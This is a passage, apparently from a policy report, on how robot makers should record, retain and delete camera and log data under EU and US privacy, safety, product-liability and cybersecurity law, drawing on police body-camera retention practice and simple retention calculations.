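In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. None has passed. One would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information that could identify someone would not necessarily count. A robot maker might then have argued that the GDPR did not cover floor maps or point clouds without names.

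The member states rejected that change when they agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. But their position would make it easier to use sensitive data for biometric verification and for training AI models, subject to safeguards. The privacy group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that the text creates "massive loopholes for AI". Final negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position, and Parliament's talks stalled at one point over a split in the largest party group, according to Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*. Manufacturers must still follow the existing rules, and those on training AI models are the most likely to loosen.

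### American law on voices and children

A product-liability and privacy litigator writes on Mondaq that an American robot maker has to comply with about 20 state privacy laws, none of which were designed for machines that continuously film and map a home, or for guests who never agreed to anything. At the federal level, the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, as it did against Ring, but usually only after the harm has occurred.

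Rules on recording audio can be stricter than those on video. Federal wiretap law generally allows someone to record a private conversation if one participant consents, but about a dozen states, including California and Pennsylvania, generally require everyone's consent. An owner who lets a robot record a chat with two guests may therefore comply with federal law but not California's. If the owner leaves the room and the guests keep talking, continued recording could also violate federal law because neither guest has consented, though the outcome may depend on whether they knew about the microphones. A robot that listens for its name and stores no other audio avoids most of this risk.

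The FTC's children's privacy rule (COPPA) requires verifiable consent from a parent before an online service collects personal data from a child under 13. It applies to services aimed at children and to companies that know they are collecting a child's data. A toy robot clearly falls under it. A general household robot may not, although a company whose staff label videos of toddlers would struggle to deny knowing that it collects children's data. Even a careful manufacturer could hardly get consent from the parents of every child who visits the home.

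COPPA also limits how long companies can keep children's data, and the FTC enforced this limit against Amazon over its Alexa voice assistant. In a May 2023 complaint, the government alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked for their deletion, and sometimes kept the transcripts even after a parent asked. Children speak differently from adults, so the recordings were valuable for training speech recognition. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million, delete certain data and stop using it to train its algorithms. A robot company that keeps children's voice recordings because they might improve its product would be taking a similar risk.

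### Illinois and the delivery robots

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which kept Sony's robot dog out of the state, is unusually powerful because individuals can sue under it. Since 2008, it has required companies to give written notice and get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face or hand geometry. Companies must also destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with them, whichever comes first.

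On 9 October 2026, two Chicago customers filed proposed class actions under this law against Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics, whose robots deliver meals. Mitchell Breidinger had received one delivery from a Coco robot, and Barry Schain three from Serve robots. They allege that cameras and lidar took 3D measurements of their faces and hands as they collected their food, and that the robots also scan people on the pavement (Oberoi, *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies of collecting customers’ hands and face*). Breidinger alleges that Coco shares data with OpenAI for AI training, and Schain alleges that Serve licenses video and lidar data to other companies. One of the suits also alleges that remote operators could watch the deliveries live (Neely, 2026, *Delivery robots need consent and trust, not only cameras*).

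Both companies deny the claims. Coco's head of government relations, Carl Hansen, said the suit misunderstands the company's technology and that "we have not collected biometric data in Chicago", so Coco could not have shared any. Serve said its robots use sensors to navigate safely and that it does not use the data to identify people or build biometric profiles. No court has yet tested the allegations.

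The cases may depend on what counts as a scan. The Illinois law excludes photographs, so an ordinary video frame of a customer may not count, but a stored set of measurements of the customer's face would. Serve's defence that it identifies nobody may not succeed by itself. In *Lewis v. Maverick Transportation*, a federal district judge in Illinois held that a plaintiff need not claim that a company used the data for identification, according to the law firm Troutman. But other courts may be less receptive to claims about built-in sensors. In February 2026, federal appeals judges put tough questions to the lawyer for a driver suing Hyundai over her car's driver-monitoring system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hyundai Biometric Privacy Case Meets Skeptical Seventh Circuit* (2026).

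The plaintiffs want $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one. If a court agreed that the robots illegally scanned 1,000 passers-by, those people could be owed at least $1 million. In the EU, if Serve identifies nobody, as it says, it would avoid the strictest biometric rules, but the GDPR would still apply. Its video of a customer collecting dinner would be personal data, so Serve would need a legal basis for recording it and a date for deleting it.

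## Laws that oblige makers to keep records

The GDPR pushes robot makers to delete what they record, but several newer EU laws require them to keep some of it. The most specific is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, which applies from 20 January 2027. It sets the safety requirements a machine must meet before anyone can sell it in the EU, and two of them concern records.

### Two records with one permitted use

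Both duties appear in Annex III, point 1.2.1, which covers control systems. The first is to keep a "tracing log" of interventions in the machine and of any safety software uploaded after it went on sale. The log must cover the five years after each upload. If in March a hospital robot starts braking too late, an inspector could use the log to check whether someone installed new braking software in February.

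The second duty applies to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy. They must record data on the safety-related decisions their software-based safety systems make and keep those data available for a year. An entry might show that the software detected a person 0.8 metres ahead and sent a stop command.

Under the regulation, both records exist "exclusively" to demonstrate that the machine meets the safety requirements, after a reasoned request from a national authority. This is a good model for compulsory recording because the duty to record comes with a limit on use. For example, a manufacturer would struggle to justify training a model on its one-year safety record under that limit.

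The regulation restricts access to the records, but it does not specify who holds them or require anyone to delete them when the one-year retention period ends. It also does not stop a manufacturer from recording the same events again for another purpose, if it has a legal basis. A strict reading would also exclude people with good reasons to see the records, such as engineers at other companies who want to learn from near misses.

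### What the records leave out

*Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft standard from CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical technology, sets out what the five-year log should contain. CENELEC sent the draft out for comment in December 2025, and a revised version had reached the final vote by October 2026, according to IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption*.

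The December draft requires each log entry to give the type of intervention and a way to order events, such as a timestamp or a count of restarts. Only an authorised procedure may delete the log, and the log must record the deletion. The manufacturer must protect the log against tampering, whereas the draft standard for the ethical black box includes no such protection against deliberate changes. The manufacturer must also explain how to read the log, so outsiders would depend less on the manufacturer.

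The log covers only changes to safety-related software and settings. Opening a safety gate does not count as an intervention, and neither does tripping a light curtain, a set of beams that stops a machine when someone crosses them. By the same logic, a remote operator could connect, look around a ward and disconnect without creating an entry. The log would help expose someone who had disabled the brakes, but it cannot replace a log of remote sessions.

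Neither duty mentions video. The five-year log plainly doesn't need it, but the one-year record is less clear, because data on a decision could include the camera images behind it. A manufacturer could argue that it needs the images to rerun its neural network, but that would justify keeping only the images from around an accident. For the rest of the year, an authority could usually check a safety system from a log of the software's detections, confidence scores and commands. A robot with four cameras, working eight hours a day, would produce about 21 terabytes of video a year. Lawmakers would probably have written this into the regulation if they had wanted hospitals to film patients on that scale.

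It is also unclear which robots count as "self-evolving". A robot that keeps learning on the ward surely does, but one whose neural network stays fixed between updates might not. The European Commission is writing a non-binding guide to the regulation, and its expert group endorsed the chapter on the five-year log on 5 November 2026. In October, the editorial group had not yet fully approved the drafts on AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

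### Why a home robot may escape

The EU's Machinery Regulation may not apply to home robots. Article 2 excludes "household appliances intended for domestic use" if they fall under the Low Voltage Directive or the Radio Equipment Directive. A robot with Wi-Fi is generally radio equipment, so a robot vacuum is almost certainly outside the regulation.

A home humanoid is harder to classify because the regulation does not define "household appliance". 1X sells NEO to do housework in people's homes, which fits the ordinary meaning of the term. But a machine that walks among children poses dangers that a washing machine doesn't. Compliance Gate's *List of Products covered by the Machinery Regulation* includes service robots and robotic lawnmowers, but it is a commercial guide with no legal authority.

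This exclusion does not cover hospital robots or pavement delivery robots, because they are not intended for domestic use. The EU could therefore require safety records for a robot that carries medicines around trained nurses but not for a home robot, even if it carries hot drinks around a toddler. Privacy is a poor justification for this difference, since a list of software changes reveals very little about a family.

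### The AI Act's logs

The EU's AI Act sets logging rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system after its sale. Under Article 19, the provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital.

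These articles do not generally require video either. Article 12 specifically requires records of input data only for systems that identify people remotely by their biometrics, and then only the input that led to a match.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk requirements. It moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of the Act's first annex to Section B, where those requirements apply only through each product's own law. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, which is detailed legislation that it adopts itself. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

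EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without eliminating them, but cautions that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain. The Commission must carry over the logging requirement in Article 12 and the provider's duty in Article 19. Article 26 is not among the provisions it must carry over, so a hospital that stores its robot's logs on its own servers might have no duty under these rules to keep them.

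The Commission will also have to decide what the new logs are for. The AI Act's logs are used to monitor systems after sale as well as to prove conformity, so copying Article 12 into the Machinery Regulation could weaken the limits on how the existing records may be used. The Commission could avoid this by keeping the two duties separate and stating a purpose for each.

An AI system in a machine is often high-risk only if it is a safety component. The European Union's July amendments narrowed that term to systems that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes systems meant solely for convenience or automation. A model that stops a robot's arm when a child comes close would qualify, but one that only plans how to fold laundry would not. Since the provider determines the intended purpose, a manufacturer could keep its main model out of the logging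 rules by giving the safety work to a separate, simpler system. That might be good engineering, but the logging duty would then not cover the model that chose most of the robot's actions.

Home robots could still come under the AI Act directly, because the Radio Equipment Directive remains in Section A. That generally requires the robot to have an AI safety component and to need an independent assessment before sale, but manufacturers can often assess radio equipment themselves.

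### What happens when someone sues

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes missing evidence expensive for manufacturers, though it does not require them to record anything. It covers products put on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that a correction in May moved forward by one day.

Suppose the guest whose laptop got wet sues the robot's manufacturer. The guest must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, such as a witness's account and a repair bill. If the guest then asks, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court must consider trade secrets and the interests of third parties, which would include other people in the video. It can also order the manufacturer to present the evidence in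 an understandable form, which would matter a lot for a log with thousands of joint readings a second.

If the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the robot was defective, though the manufacturer may try to rebut this. Chambers' *Defective by design* points out that manufacturers typically know far more about how their products work than the people injured by them, and the rule addresses this imbalance.

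A manufacturer that deleted the video on a normal schedule, before anyone complained, could argue that it had nothing to disclose. But a court must also presume a defect if the guest shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Another presumption helps claimants who can show that a defect is likely but would find it excessively difficult, for technical reasons, to prove their case. In either situation, a manufacturer without records would have little evidence to rebut the presumption.

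A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to keep everything for a long time. Injured people have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Their claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. Over ten years, each robot's decision log would take up about one terabyte, and video from its four cameras about 210 terabytes.

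Records can also defeat a manufacturer's defence. A log showing that the robot's grip was weak would be excellent evidence for the guest. A company that doubts its product might therefore prefer to record less, but the presumption about technical difficulty makes this less attractive.

The directive does much less for people whose privacy suffers. It covers death, injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data, but it covers the leak of a private video only if a product defect leads to medically recognised psychological harm. Under this law alone, a company pays for keeping too little data but rarely for keeping too much. Pressure to keep less has to come from the GDPR, which the directive leaves fully in force, through fines and its own compensation claims.

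Recordings stored at home can also end up in court. A manufacturer that shows it needs evidence for its defence can ask the court to make the claimant disclose it, so an injured owner might have to hand over video from their own kitchen.

The directive may also conflict with the Machinery Regulation. A patient hit by a hospital robot would want its one-year safety record, and the directive does not exempt that record from disclosure, but the manufacturer could argue that the record exists "exclusively" for the authorities. Courts will have to settle this. The better reading is that "exclusively" restricts what the manufacturer may do with the record but does not block a court order, because otherwise the injured patient could not use some of the best evidence.

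### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for connected products, including home robots, and most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. Annex I requires products to record and monitor relevant internal activity, including access and changes to data, services or functions. Of all these laws, the Act comes closest to requiring a session log.

The same clause lets the user opt out, which protects owners who don't want a log of their habits. But a suspicious spouse with access to the app, like the husband in Taiwan, might switch the log off before looking. Guests and cleaners have no say, because the choice belongs to the user.

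A hospital robot may have to comply with both this act and the Machinery Regulation. In CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), manufacturers complain that the regulation's security requirements are unclear and cover the same risks as the Cyber Resilience Act. Their complaint has some merit. For example, the act requires manufacturers to let users permanently remove all their data and settings, but the tracing log has to be kept for five years. A manufacturer would need to store that log separately so that a factory reset did not erase it.

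### A duty to log is not permission to film

If a hospital robot dropped a metal tray on a patient's foot, an investigator could answer several questions from the compulsory records, but none of these laws expressly requires video.

| Question | Compulsory record that might answer it |
|---|---|
| Had someone changed the safety software? | The Machinery Regulation's five-year log |
| Did the robot detect the patient? | The one-year record, if the safety system counts as self-evolving |
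| How firmly did it grip the tray? | The one-year record, if the grip also counts as a safety function |
| Was a remote operator connected? | The Cyber Resilience Act's log, unless the user opted out |
| What did the cameras see? | None |

The grip can reasonably be considered a safety function here, because Annex III requires control systems to prevent held objects from falling. The argument would be weaker if a falling tray could damage only a laptop, since the annex defines risk in terms of injury and damage to health.

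Under the GDPR, a legal obligation justifies only the processing needed to fulfil it. A manufacturer can rely on the Machinery Regulation to keep records of safety decisions for a year, but it needs another basis for keeping the video, usually a legitimate interest such as defending itself in court. Under the reasoning of the German dashcam ruling, the risk of a lawsuit could justify saving the minute of video around the tray's fall, but not ten years of video from the ward.

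The obligation to keep the decision record lasts only a year. After that, the manufacturer must delete the record under the storage limitation principle unless it has another good reason to keep it, such as a claim from the patient.

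## What is saved and for how long

None of the EU's logging laws expressly requires a robot to save video, so manufacturers have to decide how much to save and when to delete it. The more reliably a robot saves the minute around an accident, the sooner it can delete the rest of the day's video without losing evidence.

### From the sensor to deletion

The robot uses each camera image to steer and also writes it to the rolling buffer, where newer images overwrite it within a minute or so unless a trigger occurs. A trigger is an event such as a collision or a button press. It makes the robot copy the buffer to permanent storage and continue recording for a set time. The system deletes the resulting clip when its retention period ends, unless there is a stated reason to extend that period.

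In the spilled-glass example, the slip warning could trigger the recording to be saved. A robot with a 30-second buffer would save the half-minute before the slip and could add the half-minute after it. At a combined 2 megabytes a second from four cameras, the one-minute clip would take up 120 megabytes, compared with 58 gigabytes for the whole day. It would still show the bank letter and the child in pyjamas, but not the rest of the family's evening.

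The time a buffer covers depends on how many entries it holds and how often the robot writes one. The example box in Winfield and colleagues' draft standard for the ethical black box holds 400 robot data records. If a robot wrote one every two seconds, they would cover just over 13 minutes. Rose, the fictional woman who fell in her kitchen, lay on the floor for some time, so a box this small could have overwritten the evidence before her neighbour arrived. At that rate, the box would need 43,200 records to cover the previous 24 hours, when the robot kept losing its connection. An investigator could at least tell from the dates stored in the box whether it still covered the accident.

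Car recorders guard against this kind of loss. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the US road-safety regulator, requires a recorder to lock the data from any crash that deploys an air bag, so that later events cannot overwrite them. It also explains that recorders hold the latest readings in temporary memory, which loses its contents without power. A crash may cut off the battery, so capacitors store enough energy to finish copying the data. A robot needs a similar reserve, because a loss of power may itself cause the accident, as it did for the worker in the powered suit.

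### How much to save from before the trigger

The cause of an accident usually comes before the collision, so the buffer has to reach back far enough to include it. US car recorders have had to save only five seconds of driving data from before a crash, much less than the 30 seconds sometimes quoted. Researchers at Virginia Tech found that, when the driver steered to avoid a collision, the recorder missed the start of the steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of crashes at intersections and 88% of those where the car left the road.

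The researchers then used data from cars that continuously recorded everyday driving, and found that 20 seconds of recording would cover the driver's actions in 90% of the cases they studied. Much of that time is needed for intersections, which drivers take a while to approach and cross. Without intersections, 12.3 seconds would have been enough.

NHTSA adopted the 20-second figure and raised the recording rate from two readings a second to ten, so each measurement will have 201 readings instead of 11. Carmakers asked for more time, and NHTSA granted it in *Event Data Recorders* (2026). A quarter of each large manufacturer's recorder-equipped vehicles must comply from September 2028, and all of them from September 2031. The industry group Auto Innovators still thinks NHTSA overestimated the safety benefits. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposed the delay because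 the data help to explain fatal crashes.

The United States does not require carmakers to fit crash recorders, but NHTSA estimated that 99.5% of light vehicles from model year 2021 had one. Europe has required them in all new cars and vans since July 2024. The longer US recording period covers seven measurements, which include speed, braking and steering but no pictures or sound. Drivers have little reason to object to these on privacy grounds, and the extra data from one crash take up only 1.33 kilobytes.

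Police cameras save more from before the trigger, and they save pictures.

| Recorder | Time saved from before the trigger | What it saves |
|---|---|---|
| US car, existing minimum | 5 seconds | Driving data, twice a second |
| US car, new minimum | 20 seconds | Driving data, ten times a second |
| Axon police camera, default setting | 30 seconds | Usually silent video |
| Washington police camera | 2 minutes | Silent video |
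| Stockholm ticket inspector's camera | 1 minute | Video and sound |

Yu (2019), in *The Details Beyond Body-Worn Camera Footage*, explains that the sound on a police video usually starts when the officer presses record. Axon, the main supplier, lets police forces set the buffer on its Body 4 camera, which saves footage from before that moment, to up to 120 seconds. Washington's police lengthened the buffer on their cameras from 30 seconds to two minutes in May 2017, but still recorded no sound in it.

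In the Office of Police Complaints report *Enabling Sound During the Pre-Event Buffer on Body-Worn Cameras*, Washington's complaints board argues for adding sound to the buffer because it would show how an encounter began and help when an officer starts recording late. This is a good reason to save sound from police encounters, where disputes often depend on who said what. It is a weaker reason when a household robot drops a glass. Two minutes of sound from a kitchen could include a medical diagnosis or an argument about money, and the robot can save the words of any command it received without the rest of the conversation.

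A device may keep more than the length of its buffer suggests. The complaints board also describes a separate Axon feature, Video Recall, which saves what the camera captured while it was on but not actively recording. A robot company that advertises a 30-second buffer should also have to disclose any similar store of recordings.

Robot makers could choose buffer lengths as NHTSA did, by measuring how long before an accident or near miss the relevant actions begin. Twenty seconds would probably cover most collisions in a home, since a robot walking at 1.4 metres a second would travel 28 metres in that time. It would not cover a cause from earlier in the day, such as the cleaning that probably damaged the sensors on Rose's robot. Investigators would need the decision log and witnesses for that.

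### What triggers a recording

A robot can use several kinds of trigger, and each one misses some events.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual force | A hard collision or a trapped finger | A light blow to a toddler |
| Fall | The robot toppling over, or a person it detects falling | A fall in another room |
| Emergency stop | Danger that somebody notices | An injured person who can't reach the button |
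| User button | Events the software does not recognise | Events involving people who don't know about the button |
| Remote session | Everything done while an operator is connected | An intruder who bypasses the normal login |
| Complaint | Harm that emerges later | Anything the system has already deleted |

The threshold for a force trigger is hard to choose. US rules require a car's recorder to respond when the car's speed changes by 8 kilometres an hour within 0.15 seconds, but hitting a pedestrian may not slow a car that much. Similarly, a heavy robot could knock over a small child without registering much force. With a lower threshold, the robot would save footage of more of these accidents, but it would also save a clip of the family whenever it shut a stiff drawer.

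Some triggers start recording before anyone is hurt. Advanced police cameras can switch on when an officer draws a weapon, chases someone on foot or opens a patrol car door, according to *Police Body Camera Laws and Policies*. A household robot could likewise start saving video when it picked up a kettle or began to help someone out of a chair. Many of these clips would show nothing going wrong, but the robot could delete those within minutes.

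Omissions are harder for a trigger to catch. Rose's robot did not hit her, so a force trigger would not have saved the logs, and a fall trigger would have relied on the same faulty sensors that failed to detect her. A trigger for sensor or connection faults might have worked. Winfield and colleagues say the robot was also meant to call for help if she stopped moving. The robot could save its logs whenever it had not detected her for an unusually long time, although this would create false alarms every time she went out.

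Remote sessions need different treatment because the trigger would save everything the operator saw, including any images the operator should never have seen. Saving the session log and the decision log for every session is easy to justify, but saving all the video is harder to justify, particularly in bedrooms and bathrooms. Cameras in police custody raise a comparable problem. *Recommendation* (2026), from England's police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), says that the possibility of a future investigation does not justify routinely filming strip searches. If staff need a record, they can turn a body camera away and capture only the sound. People in custody face a much greater risk of abuse by officers than most households face from a robot operator, so the case for routinely filming people undressing at home is weaker still.

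A complaint usually arrives long after the buffer has overwritten the video of the event. The company can still save that video only if it has kept the day's recordings somewhere else, and to do that it would have to decide how long to keep video that no trigger has saved.

### How long police keep video

Police forces have faced this decision for years, and their answers vary widely. The Nevada Legislature requires them to keep body camera video for at least 15 days, forbids them to record general activity, and requires disciplinary rules for officers who erase video too early. The New Mexico Legislature's *An Act Relating to Law Enforcement* sets a minimum of 120 days. It allows a presumption that officers who break the camera rules acted in bad faith, and they may also have to pay damages for destroying evidence.

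The Brennan Center's *Retention and Release* lists the retention policies of about 30 American cities as of July 2019, some of which may have changed since. California's best practices, reproduced by Counsel Stack, recommend keeping videos of uses of force, arrests and incidents that lead to complaints for longer. British police normally keep routine video for about a month. The Metropolitan Police, West Midlands Police and Lincolnshire Police all keep it for 31 days.

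| Place or policy | Routine video | Flagged video |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | At least 15 days | No separate period in this law |
| Boston and Denver | 30 days | Depends on state evidence law |
| Three British forces | 31 days | Depends on the case |
| California's best practices | At least 60 days | At least 2 years |
| Chicago | 90 days | Longer for a complaint or other official purpose |
| New Mexico | At least 120 days | No separate period in this law |
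| American Civil Liberties Union's model law | 6 months | 3 years |
| New York | 18 months | Depends on state evidence law |
| Atlanta | 5 years | Depends on state evidence law |

Boston keeps police video for one month, while a civil-liberties group's model law would keep it for six, because the video's main purpose under that law is to hold officers to account. The law would also let the person in the video, as well as the officer, flag it for longer retention. That right would be valuable for a robot's bystanders, who might otherwise depend on the owner to save a clip of the robot hurting them.

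Nevada and New Mexico set minimum periods for keeping police video, so their laws protect evidence but do not stop police from keeping it for years. A household also needs a maximum, which the GDPR's storage limitation principle sets only in general terms.

How long video should be kept also depends on where it is recorded. West Midlands Police keeps video from its own fixed cameras, such as those in custody areas, for 90 days, almost three times as long as it keeps routine body camera video. This is reasonable because people in custody may be unable to complain until later. A care home could make the same argument, but its cameras would film people's daily lives, so a longer period makes most sense for shared areas such as corridors and dining rooms.

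### Video deleted too soon

Automatic deletion after a fixed period can destroy evidence even after somebody has complained. In a case that the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) reviewed, a man complained after police officers approached him in a layby. The complaint handler watched the body camera video but did not mark it as evidence, so the system deleted it after 30 days, according to the IOPC's *Recommendation* (2022). Neither the person reviewing the complaint nor anyone handling a later complaint about the same incident could see the video.

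Surrey Police accepted the recommendation and emailed new instructions to its complaint handlers in April 2022. A year later, the force deleted video of another man under a 28-day policy before anyone had considered it in his complaint, as Epsom and Ewell Times' *Surrey Police Accepts Recommendation to Improve Retention of Body-Worn Video Evidence* reports. He said an officer had filmed him for ten minutes before telling him. An email to staff was evidently not a reliable safeguard. A better system would suspend deletion automatically when it logged a complaint with a time and place.

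A default retention period determines how long a video is kept when people forget to mark it. In Surrey, an unmarked video was deleted after a month. The Durham Police Department in North Carolina keeps a video for 180 days if the officer does not choose a category for it. Durham's longer default is safer for evidence, but Surrey's gives more privacy to people recorded in videos that nobody will ever need. A robot company could use a short default for ordinary video and a long one for any clip that a trigger saved.

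The person under investigation should also have no control over deletion. In another case from the IOPC, an officer admitted recording an incident and deleting the video about five days later. He said force policy required officers to clear their recordings. Whether or not he was right, nobody else could check what the video had shown. Similarly, a robot owner who can delete recordings could destroy evidence of an injury to a cleaner.

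Short retention periods also limit routine checks. One community panel that reviews police videos wants forces to keep them for six months instead of 31 days, particularly for some stop-and-search encounters, according to material published by the IOPC. DCCS Panel's *December 2020 Report* (2020) records that police in Devon and Cornwall told another panel that its reviews did not justify keeping video for longer. With a 31-day limit, a panel that met every three months would find about two-thirds of the routine video already deleted. Robot companies could avoid this conflict by checking a random sample of session logs every week, before the related video is deleted.

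These cases show that evidence can be destroyed when complaints come late or paperwork is slow, but not how often this happens. Philadelphia's policy, as listed by the Brennan Center, allowed some time for paperwork. The public had 60 days to request a video and the police kept it for 75, which left 15 days to process a request made on the last day.

### Calculating what a retention period preserves

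Let F(T) be the share of problems that somebody raises within T days. If a company keeps all its video for T days, it will still have the video for that share of problems. Keeping video a day longer preserves more evidence, but also means storing another day of family life for every robot.

Suppose people take ten days on average to raise a problem, and the delays follow an exponential distribution. This means that a problem nobody has raised yet is equally likely to come up on any given day, however much time has passed. The formula is then:

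F(T) = 1 − e^(−T/10)

Three days of retention would preserve the video for 26% of problems, 30 days for 95%, and 90 days for almost all of them. The benefit of each extra day falls quickly, from 9.5% of problems for the first day to about 0.5% for the 31st.

The ten-day average is illustrative, since no good data exist on how long people take to complain about household robots. The calculation also assumes that the company stops the deletion as soon as someone complains. If staff took a week to stop it, a 30-day period would preserve recordings only of problems reported within 23 days, or 90% of them.

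Triggers make a much shorter period possible. Suppose they catch a share p of events, and the company keeps those clips long enough for any complaint to arrive. The total share it preserves is:

C = p + (1 − p) × F(T)

If triggers catch 80% of events and the company keeps all other video for three days, C is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.26, or about 85%. The 80% is also illustrative. A manufacturer would have to measure the real figure by staging accidents and counting how many its triggers caught.

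This arrangement stores far less video than keeping everything for 30 days, but it loses the video of about one more problem in ten. A robot that films for eight hours a day would have 240 hours of video stored under the 30-day rule. Under the three-day rule it would have 24 hours, plus the clips. If false alarms and real events produced five one-minute clips a day and the company kept them for 90 days, the clips would add 7.5 hours. The total would be 31.5 hours, 87% less than under the 30-day rule.

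That looks like a good tradeoff for most households. However, the formula assumes that people report the events that triggers miss as quickly as the others, which is probably too optimistic. A hard collision sets off the force trigger and makes someone complain the same day. Missed events tend to be quieter, so people may notice them later. If the average delay for those events were 30 days, the three-day store would preserve only 10% of them, and total coverage would fall from 85% to 82%.

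The result is very different when abuse takes a long time to surface. Contractors shared pictures from a 2020 Roomba project, but the public did not learn about the sharing until December 2022. Suppose, again for illustration, that misuse by remote operators takes an average of 180 days to surface and that triggers catch only 5% of it.

| Arrangement | Accidents, 10-day average delay | Operator abuse, 180-day average delay |
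|---|---|---|
| Keep everything for 3 days | 26% | 2% |
| Keep everything for 30 days | 95% | 15% |
| Keep everything for 90 days | Almost 100% | 39% |
| Triggers, plus 3 days of other video | 85% | 7% |

To preserve the video of 95% of operator abuse, the company would have to keep everything for 539 days, about a year and a half. An average across all problems would hide this. If one problem in ten were operator abuse and the rest were accidents, keeping video for 30 days would cover 87% of problems but lose the video of most of the abuse.

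Keeping every household's video for 18 months would be a bad solution, because it would give a dishonest employee far more to watch and might cause more abuse than it exposed. Keeping the session log for years is much better. California's best practices similarly suggest keeping routine police video for at least 60 days, but permanently keeping the logs of who accessed or deleted it.

Old session logs cannot entirely replace the video. A log can show misconduct if the owner had not approved the session, because the connection itself is the misconduct. But if the owner had approved it, the log could leave a real victim with little evidence, and no retention period that is reasonable for everyone else would fully solve this.

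### Legal holds and the OpenAI order

A legal hold is a duty to keep records past their normal deletion date because of a dispute or investigation. In the United States, the duty generally begins when a company can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even if nobody has filed one. If the company then destroys electronic evidence to deprive the other side of it, a court can tell the jury to presume it was unfavourable to the company.

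Article 18 of the EU's GDPR similarly lets people ask a company to keep data about them that it no longer needs, if they need the data for a legal claim. The guest with the wet laptop could therefore ask the robot's manufacturer to preserve the clip. The manufacturer could store it, but generally could not use it for anything else, such as training, without the guest's consent.

A hold on one clip affects few people, but a court can impose a much broader one. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for copyright infringement. They argued that users who had obtained their articles through ChatGPT might delete the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

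OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. Under the order, it had to keep deleted and temporary chats in a separate, restricted store. The order covered ordinary free and paid accounts and many business customers who used OpenAI's programming interface. It did not cover Enterprise and Edu accounts, or customers with agreements that OpenAI would retain nothing. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises, but a district judge upheld the order in June.

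The two sides later agreed to end the arrangement, and Judge Wang approved their agreement on 9 October 2025. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September, after about four and a half months. The chats it had already preserved stayed in storage for the lawsuit, even when users had asked for them to be deleted, and it had to keep preserving data from some accounts the publishers had identified.

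The publishers had a legitimate reason to worry about losing evidence, but the order covered a vast number of people with no part in the dispute. The later focus on particular accounts suggests that a narrower order might have been possible from the start. For a robot company, a hold this broad would be intrusive and expensive. If 10,000 four-camera robots each uploaded 58 gigabytes a day, the same four and a half months would produce about 79 petabytes of video from inside people's homes.

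Customers with no-retention agreements were better protected because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. A robot that overwrites its own buffer offers its owner similar protection. A court could in theory order the manufacturer to change the software to start saving video, but that would be much more intrusive than suspending deletion, and a judge should demand a far stronger reason.

Companies also need a way to end holds, because staff can easily forget a file once the dispute is over. According to the Brennan Center, Washington's police reviewed retained videos every 60 days and deleted those no longer needed for a court case or another stated reason. A manufacturer could do the same if it recorded the reason for each hold, the clips covered and the next review date.

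### Deleting every copy

Deleting a recording can be difficult because there may be several copies. The robot and the manufacturer's server may each hold one, and a labelling contractor and a repair engineer may each have downloaded their own. Even on the robot, pressing "delete" may remove only the entry the software uses to find the file, leaving the images in memory until something overwrites them. Trying to overwrite the file may still leave the old version intact, because flash memory spreads new data across the chip to reduce wear.

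Backups protect evidence from accidents, but they also reduce privacy by keeping copies of what people have deleted. South Yorkshire Police had poor backups when it lost 96,174 original recordings on 26 July 2023. Its evidence system had struggled to process body camera videos after an upgrade that May, and staff had started using a local drive as a workaround. The force did not discover the loss until August, when it investigated a storage problem.

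South Yorkshire Police had already copied 95,033 of the deleted body-worn video recordings to a new system, which suggests that it lost about 1,100. But its records were too poor to confirm the number, according to *South Yorkshire Police reprimanded following deletion of body-worn video evidence* (2025), a statement from the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator. The deleted recordings related to 126 criminal cases. The loss affected three of these, one of which might have reached a first court hearing if the video had been available.

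Greater Manchester Police lost two hours of video of a person in custody and noticed only when responding to that person's request for their data, according to Biometric Update's *Manchester police reprimanded for poor data handling after losing CCTV footage*. The force needed a reliable list of the recordings it held. *Retention of CCTV Footage*, a British government document, recommends recording each deletion as well. A deletion record needs only a file number, a time and a reason, so it can be kept longer than the video without revealing much about anyone in it.

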